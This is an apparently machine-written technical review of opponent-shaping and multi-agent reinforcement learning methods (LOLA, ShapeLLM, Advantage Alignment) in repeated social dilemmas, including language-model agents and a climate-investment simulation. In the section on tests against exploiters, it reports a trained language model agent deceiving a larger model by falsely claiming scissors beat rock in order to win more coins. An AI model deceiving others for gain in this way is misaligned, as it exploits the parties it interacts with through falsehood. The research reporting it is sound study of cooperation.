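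*DiCE* made it practical to simulate several learning steps from sampled play. It multiplies each reward by a term that equals 1 but whose derivatives account for how the agents' policies affect the sampled moves. Automatic differentiation then gives correct estimates of second and higher derivatives. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA with DiCE learned to cooperate from batches of 64 matches, while the original LOLA did not learn stably at that batch size.

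The simulated learner starts from the real co-player's current parameters, θ₂, and is still close to them after a few steps. The gradient therefore pushes the agent both to steer the learner and to respond well to a policy much like the co-player's. If that policy is extortionate, the best response is to cooperate more.

After many steps, the simulated learner may have little in common with the real co-player. The gradient still pushes the agent toward extorting a learner that adapts to it, but no longer shapes how it responds to another extorter. Both agents then try to extort each other, and neither concedes.

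Meulemans and colleagues tested this account with exact gradients and 64 seeds. Pairs of agents with few look-ahead steps cooperated, while pairs with many earned low rewards. To check whether the low-earning agents had learned to always defect, the researchers froze a policy trained with 20 look-ahead steps and trained a new naive learner against it. The learner learned to cooperate on unfair terms. It would have learned to defect against an agent that always defected, so the frozen policy must have been extortionate.

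Meulemans and colleagues then added the plain gradient for playing against the real co-player, which raised the rewards of agents with long look-aheads. It made up 25% of the update with three look-ahead steps, 40% with ten and 60% with twenty, and they left it out with one or two. These weights fit the idea that a longer look-ahead loses more information about the real co-player, although they chose the weights separately for each setting.

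Short look-aheads work because they keep the simulated learner close to the real co-player. The mistake that Willi and colleagues set out to correct, that two LOLA agents wrongly treat each other as naive, doesn't explain why they work, because the agents make it at every look-ahead length. Hutter's finding that very large look-ahead rates lowered average payoffs is consistent with the distance explanation, since one long step can also take the simulated learner far from its starting point.

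LOLA and COALA-PG estimate the gradients of similar objectives if the COALA-PG agent ignores previous matches and its naive co-player starts from another agent's current parameters. Unlike LOLA, COALA-PG counts rewards throughout the naive learner's training instead of only at the end, and it allows for randomness in the learner's updates.

### Naive learning within a match

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, asked whether in-context learning during a match could fill the role of the naive learner. If so, ordinary reinforcement learning might lead to cooperation without simulated updates or special co-players that learn faster than the rest.

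Each match lasted 100 rounds, with the same payoffs that Meulemans and colleagues used. Each learning agent played half of its matches against another learning agent and half against a co-player with a fixed memory-one policy, whose five probabilities were drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The agents had to work out from their co-player's moves which kind they faced.

Weis and colleagues tested two training methods, both with small recurrent networks. One was A2C, a standard actor-critic method. The other, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), trains a network to predict the next move, observation and reward. The agent uses this network to simulate the next 15 rounds and estimate the value Q of each action, then adjusts its predicted probability of taking that action:

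new probability ∝ predicted probability × exp(0.01 × Q)

A 10-point advantage in Q therefore raises the odds of an action by only about 10%. After 20,000 matches, PPI retrains the network on all the matches so far. It repeats this 30 times, so small changes can build up into a new policy.

Both methods led to cooperation between learning agents across 10 seeds. Partway through training, agents still began their matches by trying to extort each other, but cooperated more as the match went on. At this stage, cooperation depended on adaptation within each match. Later updates to the networks strengthened cooperation.

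### The three-step test

Weis and colleagues tested the proposed mechanism by training PPI agents in separate stages:

1. They trained an agent only against fixed memory-one policies. It learned to identify a co-player's policy during a match and switch to the best response.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it by taking advantage of how it adapted.
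3. They trained two of these extorters against each other. The agents pushed each other towards cooperation within matches, and further training increased cooperation from one match to the next.

In the second stage, the frozen agent's parameters never changed, so the extorter could influence only how that agent behaved within a match. In-context adaptation must therefore have made the frozen agent exploitable.

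The extortion was fairly weak, though. The PPI extorter earned about 0.9 per round, more than its co-player but less than the 1 each would have earned from full cooperation. An A2C extorter earned about 1.25 against a frozen A2C agent. Weis and colleagues suggest that the frozen PPI agent may have been harder to exploit, or A2C may have found a better way to exploit its opponent. The A2C extorter's behaviour was irregular and looked less like ordinary extortion.

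The third stage was also less reliable with A2C. Two A2C extorters initially moved towards cooperation, but in some of the five runs they might later return to mutual defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training. A2C agents did cooperate in the full mixed pool, where they kept playing against fixed policies. Continuing to play against varied co-players may help stabilise cooperation, but Weis and colleagues did not test this separately.

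### What happens without inference or variety

Two further experiments removed parts of the training set-up, and both ended in mutual defection.

In one experiment, Weis and colleagues told each agent before the match whom it was facing. The agent received all of the policy's probabilities if its opponent was a fixed policy, and a string of zeros if it was another learning agent. The mixture of co-players stayed the same, but the agents no longer had to infer whom they were facing.

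This experiment shows that playing against varied co-players isn't enough to produce cooperation. If agents can recognise each other, they can learn one way of playing against fixed policies and another against each other. Training against the fixed policies then need not affect how they play other learners, and they learn to play each other much as they would without the pool. If they can't tell co-players apart, they have to start every match in a way that suits both fixed policies and other learners.

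In the other experiment, Weis and colleagues removed the fixed policies, so each agent played only against another learning agent. For A2C, this tested the effect of the mixed pool alone. For PPI, they also changed the initial training data from matches between memory-one policies to random sequences of moves. PPI's failure could therefore come partly from starting with a worse model of how players respond.

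Mistaken beliefs might also explain why PPI agents seem to cooperate. Weis and colleagues proved that PPI's training has at least one resting point under certain smoothness assumptions, but they did not show whether the agents cooperate there. Even an agent that perfectly predicts the matches it plays can be wrong about actions it never takes. It might keep cooperating because its model overestimates the consequences of defecting. Such errors can't explain all the results, however, because A2C agents also learned to cooperate and they have no such model.

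### How much depends on the pool

The agents learned to cooperate with each other, but not from the example of the fixed policies in the pool, against which defection was often the better choice. In a long match with these payoffs, always cooperating earns more than always defecting against only about 7% of random memory-one policies. Weis and colleagues found that their agents usually defected once they had identified a fixed co-player that did not behave like tit-for-tat.

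The pool must still be varied enough to make adaptation worthwhile. If every fixed co-player always defected, an agent could always defect and ignore the history of the match. It would then have no in-context learning for another agent to exploit, so cooperation could not emerge in the proposed way. The same would be true if every fixed co-player always cooperated, because the best response would still be to defect every time.

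Weis and colleagues report results for only one mixture, in which half of the matches are against evenly distributed random policies. Their experiments don't show how few of these matches would be enough, or whether a narrower range of policies would work. In the exact analysis by Meulemans and colleagues, any positive weight on naive learners makes defection unstable, but this doesn't guarantee that agents reach full cooperation in a reasonable time. With sampled play, noise could also hide the effect of a few useful encounters.

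Variety can also come from differences in learning rates, which were enough for cooperation in the populations of gradient learners studied by Wolfe and Plotkin. Those differences preserved responsive agents while others became defectors, but a pool of naive or fixed co-players gives agents a direct reason to become responsive.

### The cost to naive partners

The agents cooperate with each other partly because they have learned to exploit naive learners. A naive learner facing an extorter with an extortion factor of 3 earns 0.43 per round once it always cooperates. This is more than the 0 it would get from mutual defection, but less than half of what it would get from mutual cooperation. In CleanUp-lite, naive learners also benefited from better-trained partners while doing more than their share of the work.

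Naive learners are not guaranteed even a small benefit. M-FOS and DUOS pushed some of them below the payoff they could have secured by always defecting.

Unconditional cooperators do worse, because the best response to them is to defect in every round, which gives the agent a payoff of 2 and the co-player a payoff of −1. Training agents to find the best response to every co-player in the pool therefore encourages them to exploit the partners who cooperate most reliably.

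## Language model agents trained against one another

Pairs of language models that learn selfishly from each other's play end up defecting, as small networks do. An untrained network usually acts at random, whereas a pretrained language model often cooperates before any training on the game, and reinforcement learning then removes that cooperation. ShapeLLM (an adaptation of M-FOS) and Advantage Alignment (a relative of LOLA that requires less computation) both change this outcome.

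### Turning a language model into a player

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of agents built on gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model. Each agent had its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that PPO adjusted while the original model stayed fixed. The prompt gave the possible actions and the payoffs, and the model answered with one token, such as C or D. If an agent produced a token that wasn't one of the actions, it received a penalty, and the round didn't enter either player's history.

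The only history in a naive learner's prompt was the outcome of the last round, so the learner saw only five prompts, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes. Although the model has about two billion parameters, five probabilities describe its policy in this game, apart from the occasional invalid token.

The other agent, the shaper, also saw how often each outcome had occurred, for example "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". These counts carried over between matches, so they could show how the co-player was changing. A trial consisted of five matches of 20 rounds, with five such series in parallel. The naive learner updated after every match to raise its reward in that match, while the shaper updated only at the end of the trial to raise its total reward over all five matches.

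### Cooperative but unresponsive

Garcia Segura and colleagues used prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. This is a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, with one point added to each payoff, so the threshold c/b is one third. Two naive learners ended in mutual defection in all five runs. Giving one of them a count of the outcomes so far in the current match made no difference.

The models' starting policies suggest why. For a later experiment, Garcia Segura and colleagues measured how often the untrained model cooperated when different letters stood for cooperating and defecting:

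| Letters for C and D | First move | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H and K | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| N and Y | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| I and X | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

If the model's own move comes first in these labels, as it does in the prompts, none of the three policies responds enough to the co-player's moves to make cooperation worthwhile. With H and K, the model cooperated in most rounds, but about equally often whether its co-player had cooperated or defected. With N and Y, it cooperated more often after its co-player defected. The baseline pairs used the letters C and D, so this explanation holds only if their starting policies were similarly unresponsive.

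### How the shaper exploits a naive learner

The table shows average rewards per round after training. In the cooperative prisoner's dilemma, the shaper got 6 points for mutual cooperation instead of 3.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching Pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
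| Cooperative prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, these rewards imply that the naive learner cooperated in more than 99% of rounds and the shaper in about 3%. A fixed extortion strategy has to leave its co-player at least 1 point per round, which would limit the shaper to 3.67 points. Like M-FOS, the shaper pushed its co-player well below 1 point per round.

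In Matching Pennies, the pair alternated evenly between heads-heads and tails-tails, the two outcomes that the shaper wins. In Chicken, the shaper nearly always drove straight and its co-player swerved. Two naive learners also settled on one driver swerving and the other going straight, but which one swerved varied between runs, so each averaged a payoff of 2.

The change was only partly abrupt. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents cooperated a lot at first. The shaper then cut its cooperation sharply, held it steady while the learner kept cooperating, and later reduced it slowly. In chicken, the shaper's probability of swerving fell sharply early in training. The published curves average five runs, so behavior in individual runs may have changed more suddenly than the curves show.

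Some of this exploitation may come from a lack of exploration. By the end of training, the naive learner defected roughly once in 400 rounds, but each of its updates used only 100 rounds, so most updates contained no evidence that defecting would earn a higher reward. Garcia Segura and colleagues had a similar problem when they reversed the order of the actions in the prompt. Both models began by cooperating in about 99% of rounds, and in some runs their policies didn't change until the researchers added a temporary reward for randomness. With that reward, the shaper earned 3.99.

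Training a fresh naive learner against the final shaper would show how much the earlier matches contributed. Lee and colleagues ran a similar test on DUOS, but no one has run one on ShapeLLM.

### Steering a learner towards cooperation

In the cooperative prisoner's dilemma, an extra reward made mutual cooperation the shaper's best outcome, while the naive learner still had the usual incentive to defect. Judging by their rewards, both cooperated in at least 94% of rounds. Two naive learners with the same payoffs defected in all ten runs, so the extra reward wasn't enough to produce cooperation without shaping.

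Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs. That would have made unconditional cooperation the shaper's best choice in every round, and the co-player would have defected.

Cooperation is easier in Stag Hunt because nobody gains by defecting against a cooperator. Nine in ten pairs of naive learners still settled on the worse equilibrium, in which both hunt hare. With a shaper, every run ended with both hunting stag.

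None of these experiments shows two selfish language models learning to cooperate in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. M-FOS agents learned to do so after a curriculum that ended in self-play, but Garcia Segura and colleagues didn't train two shapers against each other.

### Deriving Advantage Alignment

LOLA requires second derivatives, which are impractical to compute for a language model with billions of parameters. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) derives a shaping term that requires only first derivatives. The term uses the advantage A = Q − V, which is how much more a player can expect to receive after a given pair of moves than it would on average in the same situation. A¹ is the agent's advantage and A² is the co-player's.

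The derivation begins with an assumption from an earlier method, LOQA (Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness). The co-player chooses each move b with a probability proportional to exp(β·Q²(s, b)), so it favours moves that it expects to pay off. What pays off for the co-player depends on how the agent will respond. The agent's parameters therefore affect the co-player's choices, and the agent's payoff gradient has two parts:

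∇₁V₁ = average of Σₜ γᵗ·A¹ₜ × [∇₁ log π₁(aₜ) + ∇₁ log π₂(bₜ)]

The first part is the ordinary policy gradient. For the second, the assumption gives ∇₁ log π₂(bₜ) = β·∇₁Q²(sₜ, bₜ), apart from a normalising term that averages out. The agent influences Q² through its later moves, and the policy gradient formula gives the size of that influence as a sum of terms A²·∇₁ log π₁ over later rounds. Each earlier A¹ therefore multiplies each later A². Grouping the products by the agent's later move gives a modified advantage:

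A*ₜ = A¹ₜ + βγ × (Σₖ γᵗ⁻ᵏ·A¹ₖ, over earlier rounds k) × A²ₜ

The agent then follows the ordinary policy gradient with A* in place of A¹. The sum in brackets measures how well the agent has done in earlier rounds, and A²ₜ measures how good the current moves are for the co-player. Their product reinforces moves that help the co-player if earlier rounds went well for the agent, and moves that hurt the co-player if they went badly. The parameter β sets the strength of this effect.

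The discounting inside the brackets is partly a practical choice, since a strict derivation would give every earlier round the same weight. In some experiments, Duque and colleagues used an undiscounted sum divided by the number of rounds so far, which they say worked better.

LOQA's shaping term is the same except that it multiplies each earlier A¹ by one minus the probability of the co-player's move in that round. LOQA must also sum over all the co-player's possible actions, which is intractable when actions are continuous. Duque and colleagues showed that, under a strong assumption about the policy's parameters, LOLA's update can take a similar form, as a product of the two players' advantages.

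### When helping the co-player is reinforced

Suppose an agent and its co-player each cooperate with probability one half in every situation, with b = 2, c = 1, β = 1 and γ = 0.9. Each earns 0.5 per round on average. In the first round, the agent defects and its co-player cooperates, so the agent earns 2 and its advantage is +1.5. In the second round, the multiplier on the co-player's advantage is 0.9 × 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.215.

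Cooperating in the second round lowers the agent's own expected payoff to 0.5 below average and raises the co-player's to 1 above average. The modified advantage of cooperating is therefore −0.5 + 1.215 × 1 = +0.715, and the update makes cooperation more likely. The ordinary policy gradient would make it less likely. The same calculation for all four outcomes gives:

| First round (agent's move first) | Agent's advantage | Multiplier | Modified advantage of cooperating next |
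|---|---|---|---|
| CC | +0.5 | +0.405 | −0.095 |
| DC | +1.5 | +1.215 | +0.715 |
| CD | −1.5 | −1.215 | −1.715 |
| DD | −0.5 | −0.405 | −0.905 |

On average, the modified advantage of cooperating is +0.31 after the co-player has cooperated and −1.31 after it has defected, so the agent becomes more responsive. Cooperation is reinforced when the multiplier exceeds c/b, which is one half here. After mutual cooperation, the multiplier is just below this threshold, and β would have to be above about 1.23 for it to exceed one half. As with LOLA, shaping doesn't directly affect the first move, because no rounds come before it.

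The extra term doesn't always vanish at a Nash equilibrium, although Duque and colleagues state that it does. Their proof relies on the fact that a player in equilibrium can't gain by changing its own move, but the formula uses the co-player's advantage for the pair of moves, and the agent's move can still help or harm the co-player. For example, when two equalizers play the donation game, neither can gain by changing its policy, yet the extra term makes both more responsive.

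The term vanishes when both players act deterministically, for example when both always defect. Advantage Alignment therefore has to take effect before a pair settles into constant defection.

### Results with small networks

Duque and colleagues trained recurrent networks that could remember a whole 16-round match of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Over ten runs, the agents learned a policy close to tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, they cooperated with each other and with unconditional cooperators, and a program that always defected couldn't exploit them. A run took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

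They also tested a negotiation game in which two agents divide items that they value differently. Agents trained with ordinary PPO asked for as much of every item as possible. PPO agents trained on the sum of both rewards cooperated with each other, but ordinary PPO agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other without being easy to exploit, although training was so unstable that the researchers used the best point in each run instead of the last.

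Commons Harvest is a larger test, in which seven agents pick apples that stop growing back if too few are left nearby. The agents' behavior depended heavily on β, the strength of the shaping term. With β = 0.5, agents in most runs ate apples as fast as they could. With β = 1, they guarded individual bushes and harvested them moderately. With β = 2, they rotated between bushes and earned the most as a group, but greedy newcomers could exploit them. The best of ten agents scored 1.63 in the standard evaluation, compared with 0.94 for the strongest competing method.

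Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the method's published results when they tested DUOS.

### Training larger language models

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, applied Advantage Alignment to Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters. One model played both sides, and training adjusted only an adapter. Each match had ten rounds, and the team found no difference when match lengths were random. They used three games:

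- **The repeated prisoner's dilemma**, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt didn't name the game and called the actions A and B.
- **Splitting items.** Two agents divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each agent, and both know all the values.
- **Trust-and-Split.** Two agents divide ten coins, which are worth 10 each to one of them and 1 each to the other. Each agent sees only its own rock-paper-scissors hand, and the better hand determines who values the coins more. The agents exchange messages before they submit their proposals.

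If the two agents together ask for more than is available, the game divides the items in proportion to their requests. An agent can therefore always get more by asking for more, but both do better over time if each item goes to the agent that values it more.

For the naive baseline, Piche and colleagues used GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares each match with other matches from the same random starting conditions. All the Qwen, Llama and Gemma models they trained became greedy. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model started above the mutual-defection payoff and drifted down to it. In the other two games, Qwen models improved briefly first, but Llama and Gemma models did not. In Trust-and-Split, agents told each other the truth about their hands and then asked for all the coins.

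Advantage Alignment led to much more cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents averaged 2.96 points per round over three runs, close to the 3 points for full cooperation. The table shows average rewards in the other two games over eight runs, with the first-named agent's reward listed first.

| Pair | Splitting items | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
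| Advantage Alignment and its copy | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Cooperator and greedy | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |

The agents lost little to greedy co-players, but they took advantage of unconditional cooperators, who never retaliate.

### What made the language models cooperate

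When Piche and colleagues removed the shaping term by setting β to zero and kept the rest of the training the same, the agents became greedy in every run of all three games. This is good evidence that the term was necessary for cooperation. The training still included matches against earlier versions of the agent, but these alone didn't produce cooperation. Weis and colleagues had obtained cooperation from ordinary reinforcement learning with small sequence models, but their pool of opponents contained randomly drawn policies, which are far more varied than an agent's past versions.

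Even with the shaping term, agents splitting items fell back to the greedy payoff when training left out their earlier versions. In Trust-and-Split, agents stopped improving without the comparison between matches with the same starting conditions, probably because differences in luck hid the effects of the agents' choices.

The shaping term contains a product of two advantages, which is also positive when both are negative. Piche and colleagues report that if the term is too strong, agents can learn to increase it by making their own outcomes worse. They therefore chose the smallest weight β that reliably prevented greedy play in each game.

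Training sometimes failed. One of eight runs was unstable in the prisoner's dilemma, and two stayed at the greedy payoff in each of the other games. In these runs, the software that generated text and the software that trained the model came to assign different probabilities to the same output. This led to bad updates and eventually to malformed answers, so the failures may have had little to do with the game. With the same settings, all three runs of another model, Olmo3 7B, broke down after about 400 steps.

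The two sides shared the same weights, so they were not independent learners. Sharing weights doesn't by itself explain the cooperation, since the runs without the shaping term did so too. The shaping term also requires each side to know the other's advantages during training, which competing companies might not disclose. Whether two separately trained language models would cooperate under this method is an open question.

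### Tests against exploiters

Piche and colleagues next froze one agent and trained a naive learner to earn as much as possible from it. The first frozen agent was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model, set to low reasoning effort. In Trust-and-Split, the learner did badly at first but began to exploit the larger model after about 50 training steps. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and asked for fewer coins. In a single run against GPT-5 nano, the learner began to exploit its opponent after about 150 steps.

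A naive learner trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent couldn't exploit it and, in eight runs, learned to cooperate. Such a learner learns to cooperate only when its co-player responds to its behavior, so this result is better evidence of reciprocity than high rewards between copies of the agent, which unconditional cooperators would also earn.

A shaper would be a harder test than a naive learner. M-FOS, a shaper, exploited LOLA by influencing its updates, and an Advantage Alignment agent that is still learning might have a similar weakness. A frozen agent can't be exploited this way because it no longer updates.

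### A climate-investment simulation

Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, tested Advantage Alignment in an economic simulation called InvestESG. The agents were small neural networks, not language models. Over 100 simulated years, five companies decide how much of their capital to spend on reducing climate risk, and three investors decide which companies to fund. The probability of each kind of extreme weather event in year t is:

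P = μt / (1 + λU) + P₀

Here U is the total that all companies have spent on mitigation so far, and λ measures how effective that spending is. If λ is very low, mitigation isn't worthwhile even for the group. If it is high enough, a selfish company will pay for mitigation by itself. Duque and colleagues proved that a simplified version of the simulation has a social dilemma between these extremes, where each company would rather leave the spending to others.

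The original settings did not produce a clear dilemma. Agents trained with PPO behaved much the same even when investors cared almost only about companies' environmental scores. The researchers therefore made mitigation 70 times as effective. This change makes the simulation a better test of cooperation but a weaker guide to real climate policy, because the original value came from estimates of what mitigation would cost.

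With this change, Advantage Alignment agents produced more total wealth than PPO agents, including those with environmental incentives. They also spent the least on mitigation while reaching the same final climate risk, the lowest possible. They spent when the risk rose and shared the cost, whereas PPO agents spent erratically and too much.

This result is odd for a social dilemma, in which selfish companies would be expected to spend too little. Advantage Alignment seems to have helped mainly by improving timing and coordination. The comparison with PPO is also inexact, because companies trained with Advantage Alignment shared one set of weights and investors shared another, while the PPO agents learned separately. Duque and colleagues chose the arrangement that worked better for each method.

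Training PPO agents on the sum of everyone's rewards worked with up to two companies and two investors, but not with more. Advantage Alignment kept working with up to ten agents. The researchers suspect that in a larger group it is harder to tell from the total reward which agent's action made a difference.

They also offer an explanation for why Advantage Alignment favours cooperation early in training. The network that estimates future rewards lags behind an improving policy, so it underestimates those rewards. The agent's past advantages are then positive on average, which gives positive weight to the co-players' advantages, much like training on shared rewards. This bias fades as the estimates catch up. The bias can't explain the language model results, because GRPO measures each match against others in its group, so the advantages average zero by construction.

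### Prior knowledge as a rival explanation

Language models have probably read about the prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat during pretraining, so when they seem to learn to reciprocate, they could be recalling a known strategy. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, without any training on the game, cooperated at least as much as a typical person over 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma.

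Piche and colleagues replaced the game's name and action labels, which makes it harder for a model to recall the game, but it could still recognise the payoffs. Their test of prompts is more informative. When they told an untrained model to play tit-for-tat, it did so fairly well in the prisoner's dilemma, so training may only have needed to bring out a strategy the model could already follow. In the other two games, Advantage Alignment produced robust cooperation but similar instructions did not.

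Prior knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the same pretrained model became greedy without the shaping term, and small networks with no pretraining learned something close to tit-for-tat when trained with that term. Pretraining might still make reciprocity easier to find or quicker to learn. Training the same architecture from random weights would test this, although the model would first have to learn to produce valid answers.

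Prior habits can also determine which equilibrium agents reach. In a control experiment on chicken, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners extra information about past rounds. That learner got the equilibrium that favored it in 80% of runs, but it got the worse one in every run when they changed only the letters that stood for its co-player's actions, so the information did not reliably help. The new letters had changed how often the co-player swerved at the start. A shaper facing a co-player with the same new letters still earned 2.99, so shaping overcame the change in starting behavior.

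The starting point also depends on how a model was trained before the game and how much history it sees. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of seven model families before and after they were trained as assistants. Copies of each version played each other for 200 rounds and could see either the last two rounds or the last 40. Seeing more history reduced average cooperation across six games in every assistant-trained version. A naive learner in ShapeLLM sees only the last round, so its early cooperation may not carry over to models that see more history.

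## Finding the moment of change in saved parameters

Copies of two agents saved throughout training can reveal a move towards cooperation before it appears in the rewards. For small policies, simple arithmetic is enough to detect the move. Neural networks need less direct methods, and the two described below come from research on networks that learn alone. No published study appears to have applied either method to agents that learn against each other in a repeated social dilemma.

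### Reading a small policy

A checkpoint, or saved copy, of a reactive learner contains two numbers, reciprocity p and forgiveness q. Wolfe and Plotkin plotted both for every agent at every learning step. The plots show the unforgiving state, which is an early sign of a population's outcome.

For a pair of naive learners, the most useful plot shows each player's responsiveness alongside the threshold c/b (or c/(γb) with a discount factor γ). When player 2's responsiveness crosses the threshold, player 1's incentive changes direction, whatever the two players are earning at the time, and rewards can even be moving the other way. The identical LOLA learners described earlier reached the threshold while their cooperation rate was still falling.

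A single crossing is a poor predictor of cooperation, though. In the earlier example of two unequal naive learners, one player started well above the threshold, but both ended up defecting. Cooperation requires both players to stay above the threshold.

Memory-one policies need more care because their response to the co-player can depend on the player's own last move. Win-stay, lose-shift copies the co-player's last move after cooperating but does the opposite after defecting. These two responses average to zero, so anyone tracking a single responsiveness score would miss a change to this strategy. Plotting all five probabilities and computing each player's payoff gradient from the two saved policies is safer.

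The same approach works for a network of any size that sees only the last round. Garcia Segura and colleagues tracked their language models' average rewards and how often each outcome occurred during training, but five queries per checkpoint would have measured a naive learner's policy directly. Outcome frequencies are a weak substitute because, when both players nearly always defect, play contains almost no examples of how either would respond to cooperation.

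### Sudden rewards from steady parameters

A jump in rewards does not require a jump in parameters. For two identical reactive players with forgiveness q and responsiveness r, the earlier equations for the long-run cooperation rate x reduce to:

x = q/(1 − r)

In this example, forgiveness stays at 0.05 while responsiveness rises by 0.01 at every update. This path isolates the effect of the formula, but it doesn't come from a learning rule. The rewards are calculated with b = 1 and c = 0.5.

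| Update | Responsiveness | Cooperation rate | Reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10% | 0.05 |
| 80 | 0.8 | 25% | 0.13 |
| 90 | 0.9 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 95 | 0.95 | 100% | 0.50 |

The cooperation rate takes 90 updates to reach 50% and only five more to reach 100%, although the parameters change at the same speed throughout. Responsiveness passes the threshold of one half at update 50, when the players still defect in nine rounds out of ten, so someone reading the parameters would have 40 updates' notice before cooperation reached 50%. An experimenter who saved a checkpoint only every ten updates would still see responsiveness cross the threshold, but the rise in cooperation from 50% to 100% would happen between two checkpoints.

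In the gradient populations described earlier, the parameters also change faster, which makes rewards rise even more steeply. In Q-learners, the policy changes abruptly while the stored values change smoothly.

Whether a change looks sudden also depends on which numbers count as the parameters. If the log-odds of cooperating rise steadily from −4 to 4, the probability rises from 2% to 98%, with about four fifths of the change in the middle half of the period. A training run that looks steady in a plot of the log-odds can therefore look fairly sudden in a plot of the probability. Anyone who reports a jump should say whether it occurred in the stored parameters, the policy or the rewards.

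### Principal component analysis of the training path

A network that remembers a whole match can respond to far too many histories for anyone to plot them all. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces its path through training to a few coordinates:

1. Save many checkpoints during training.
2. Run every checkpoint on the same fixed inputs and write its outputs as one long row of numbers.
3. Stack the rows into a table and subtract the average row from each.
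4. Find the direction in which the rows vary most. Then find the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on.
5. Plot each checkpoint's position along the first two or three of these directions, called principal components.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, used this method on small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Each transformer saw pairs of numbers generated by a hidden linear rule and had to predict the next value. It could learn a method that works for any rule, or memorise the rules in its training data. Carroll and colleagues trained 24 transformers on different numbers of rules and saved 2,203 checkpoints of each. They recorded every checkpoint's predictions on 512 sequences and analysed all 24 paths together.

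The second component separated the general method from memorisation, although the researchers had not included either ideal solution in the analysis. They added both to the plot afterwards as reference points. With 16 to 128 rules, the networks first moved towards the general method and then turned towards memorisation, at about the time their error on new rules was lowest. The plot therefore helped explain a change that a separate test also detected, but it did not show the change in advance.

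The method would be easy to apply to games, with match histories as the fixed inputs and both agents' probabilities of cooperating after each history as the outputs. Always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift could serve as reference points. The choice of histories would matter because hardly any from the agents' own matches during mutual defection would contain cooperation, so PCA could miss that the agents were becoming more likely to return it.

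### Smooth curves from random walks

PCA also produces smooth, meaningful-looking paths from pure noise. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved this for random walks with many more dimensions than steps. In a long walk, component number k holds a share of the variance equal to:

6/(π²k²)

The first component therefore explains about 61% of the variance and the second about 15%, even though the walk has no preferred direction. The position along component k follows a cosine wave, so plotting two components against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the figure that two combined oscillations trace. For the first two components, this curve is a parabola that turns exactly halfway through the walk, although nothing about the walk changes there.

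Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then compared these curves with those from real training, using ResNet-50, an image recognition network with about 25 million parameters, trained for 150,000 steps. Its paths looked much like those of a random walk, except that the first component had more of the variance, which suggests a steady drift in one direction. A smooth curve with most of its variance in two components is therefore not evidence that training went through distinct stages.

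Carroll and colleagues trusted the turn in their plots only because it agreed with the error on new rules. They also found that evenly spaced checkpoints gave noticeably different curves from checkpoints concentrated early in training. A simple check is to repeat the analysis without the last third of the run. If the turn moves to the new midpoint, it is probably an artefact. PCA is also awkward for forecasting, because each new checkpoint can change the components and so redraw the earlier path.

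Using raw weights instead of outputs adds another problem, because the result depends on how the network is parameterised. If a programmer rewrites a network so that one weight is ten times as large but the agent behaves the same, that weight's variance grows a hundredfold and may dominate the first component. POLA avoids this kind of dependence by measuring changes in the policy, and recording outputs avoids it here.

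### The local learning coefficient

The second tool, the local learning coefficient (LLC), measures how degenerate the loss surface is around a checkpoint. The loss is the quantity that training reduces, such as prediction error or the negative of an agent's payoff. The surface is degenerate at a point if some changes to the parameters leave the loss the same. The LLC, written λ, describes how quickly the volume of nearby parameters with almost minimal loss shrinks as the allowed excess loss ε gets smaller. Apart from a possible logarithmic factor, this volume is proportional to ε^λ.

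Here are three surfaces with two parameters, u and v, and a minimum at zero:

| Loss | Area with loss below ε is proportional to | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | ε | 1 |
| u² | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| u⁴ | ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |

Where the loss is shaped like an ordinary bowl, every parameter adds one half to the LLC. A parameter that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing, and one that affects it only weakly adds less than one half. The LLC is therefore a kind of effective parameter count, and researchers use it to measure a network's complexity.

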